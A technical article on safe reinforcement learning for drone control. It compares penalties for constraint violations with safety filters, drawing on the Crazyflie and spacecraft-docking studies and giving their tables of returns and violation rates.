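| Early crashes | Flying on costs more than the crash penalty | Crash penalty and the sign of the step rewards |
| Refusal to descend | The penalties are too large together, or a graded penalty starts too high | Weights, threshold and penalty shape |
| Clean training, but violations in new conditions | The simulator left out gusts, delays or sensor errors | Simulator conditions and threshold margin |

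The same bad behaviour can come from a bad reward or from bad training. To tell them apart, the designer can write a simple controller that does the job acceptably, such as by holding 36 metres and following a fixed route, and score it with the full reward. If the controller scores higher than the trained policy, training has failed to find a better policy. If the trained policy scores higher despite its bad behaviour, the reward is wrong. This resembles one of Knox and colleagues' checks, which tests whether the reward function ranks two trajectories in the order that people agree on.

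### What a correct penalty cannot do

Even a penalty of the right size does not prevent violations during training. In tests by Oh and colleagues, a simulated car learned to avoid walls and pillars because each collision ended the episode. It collided many times before its violations levelled off as training converged.

A correct penalty also doesn't guarantee that an imperfect learner will be safe. The proofs that a finite penalty is enough apply to optimal policies, and a nearly optimal return doesn't imply nearly perfect safety. On a ten-minute flight in still air, the best safe return is 420 without discounting. Breaking the limit for one second lowers the return by 5, so a drone that does this on every flight can still come within about 1.2% of the best return.

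### Safety filters

A *safety filter*, also called *run time assurance*, checks each action before the drone carries it out and replaces any action that it predicts will lead to a violation. Unlike the penalty, which changes what the policy learns to do, the filter limits what the drone can do even if the policy has learned badly.

Suppose the drone must stay above 30 metres. It is at 50 metres, descending at 12 m/s, and can brake at up to 5 m/s². Full braking now would stop it at 35.6 metres, but the policy's action is to keep descending at 12 m/s for another second. That would bring the drone to 38 metres, and it would then need 14.4 metres to stop. Its lowest point would be 23.6 metres, so the filter rejects the action. One type of filter switches to full braking. Another makes the smallest change that keeps the drone safe, here by braking at about 2.4 m/s² for the next second.

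The filter does the same calculation as the speed-dependent indicator, but it blocks the action instead of penalizing it. More complex machines need other methods. Oh and colleagues describe filters that simulate future motion with a model, filters that slow the system as it approaches the edge of a known safe set, and filters based on reachability.

They also prove that a perfect filter need not reduce the return in the long run. A perfect filter changes an action only if that action could take the system out of the safe set. The filter therefore leaves every safe policy unchanged and makes every unsafe policy safe. The best policy with the filter is then also the best for the constrained problem. The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every episode starts in the safe set, and that the dynamics don't change over time.

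In their experiments, one filter simulated each proposed action followed by a learned manoeuvre that stopped the car. Because a stationary car was known to be safe, this filter allowed no violations during training on either of two tasks, across five seeds. Another filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with either of two unfiltered methods. Both filters gave final returns at least as high as those of the unfiltered methods.

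#### The Crazyflie study

In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024, published in a journal in January 2025), Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig compared indicator penalties with filters on the Crazyflie 2.0, a small research quadrotor. In simulation, the drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, making 50 decisions per second. It earned up to 1 per step for staying close to the path, so the highest possible return was 250. The permitted space was 5% smaller than the path, so following the path exactly would break the limits. The drone also had limits on speed, tilt and rotation.

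The standard version subtracted a fixed penalty β for each violating step. The filtered version made three changes:

- A filter checked every training action by planning 20 steps ahead.
- The reward included a penalty, with weight α, on the squared size of each correction.
- Episodes started only in states from which the filter could find a safe continuation.

The researchers trained each version with five seeds and tested it from 100 starting states, with and without the filter.

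| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Violating training steps | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| β = 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 74.5% | 2.8 ms |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |

The filter's clearest benefit was safety during training. The remaining 0.22% of violations arose because the researchers let the filter exceed the limits slightly when it could find no other solution. In testing, every version stayed within the limits with the filter on but broke them without it.

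The best filtered version had a return only 2% higher than the best standard one, and the returns had a standard deviation of about 14. The fastest filtered version learned to pass a return of 200 in 1.8 times fewer steps than the fastest standard one, but each step took about five times as long to compute.

Larger indicator penalties did not solve the problem, because training failed to converge with β above 1. At β = 1, a violating step already earns at most zero, so the high violation rate probably comes more from difficulty in learning than from too small a weight.

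The comparison also favours the filtered version because only that version was guaranteed to start from recoverable states. Hamilton and colleagues criticise this practice in safety research because it makes the problem easier for the safe method. However, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the changes separately and found that filtering the actions by itself removed most of the violations.

After training in a more realistic simulator, the controllers then flew real drones in a slower figure of eight. Each controller made five flights with the filter on. The highest possible return was 375.

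| Training | Return | Violating training steps | Rate of change of the commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 263.5 | 47.7% | 237.3 |
| β = 1 | 311.7 | 14.3% | 143.8 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 316.1 | 6.3% | 199.9 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 305.5 | 2.7% | 154.0 |

Training with the filter raised the return by 20% compared with no penalty, but by only 1.5% compared with a penalty of 1. The filter's guarantee was weaker on the real drone because it holds only if the model's errors stay within an assumed bound. The researchers set that bound at 0.0515, although the largest error they had measured was 0.1267. Five flights are too few to compensate for the weaker guarantee. Even if none of them had a violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation probability would be 45%.

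#### Chattering

A filter can make a drone fly jerkily. If the policy keeps steering towards the limit and the filter keeps pushing it back, the drone oscillates near the boundary, which engineers call *chattering*. The last column of the table shows how sharply the commands changed. Training with the filter and α = 1, the value that gave the highest return, reduced this by 16% compared with no penalty, while the ordinary indicator penalty reduced it by 39%.

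*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reported that chattering fell by more than a factor of four when the filter evaluated its corrections over several future steps instead of only the next one.

#### Dependence on the filter

A policy trained with a filter may rely on it. In the simulated Crazyflie tests, the version with α = 1 had the highest return with the filter and one of the lowest without it. With α = 10, the average return was the same with or without the filter, probably because the larger penalty taught the policy to avoid needing corrections.

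Hamilton and colleagues studied this dependence with 880 agents on a pendulum task and two spacecraft docking tasks. On the two-dimensional docking task, agents that trained with one type of filter and no penalty docked successfully in 92% of tests with the filter on and 34% with it off. Agents penalised whenever the filter intervened had a smaller gap, succeeding in 73% of tests with the filter on and 46% with it off. On the three-dimensional task, agents with this penalty did about equally well with the filter on (89%) and off (92%).

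Hamilton and colleagues concluded that an ordinary penalty for violations, with no filter in training, was the most effective setup unless training itself had to be safe. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, who worked with the Crazyflie drone, instead recommend training with the filter. The two groups judged success differently. Hamilton and colleagues looked for the policy that performed best without a filter, while Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues intended to keep the filter on in use. A designer should train for whichever setup the drone will fly with, and test with the filter both on and off.

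The tests should also count how often the filter intervenes. *Learning When to Act* (2026), which trains controllers to choose both an action and how long to hold it, found that a reward for stability could not replace the filter. In one pendulum experiment with a fixed holding time, the filter intervened on 80.6% of steps. When the filter intervenes that often, a test without violations is little evidence that the policy itself is safe, and a fault in the filter would leave the system with almost no protection.
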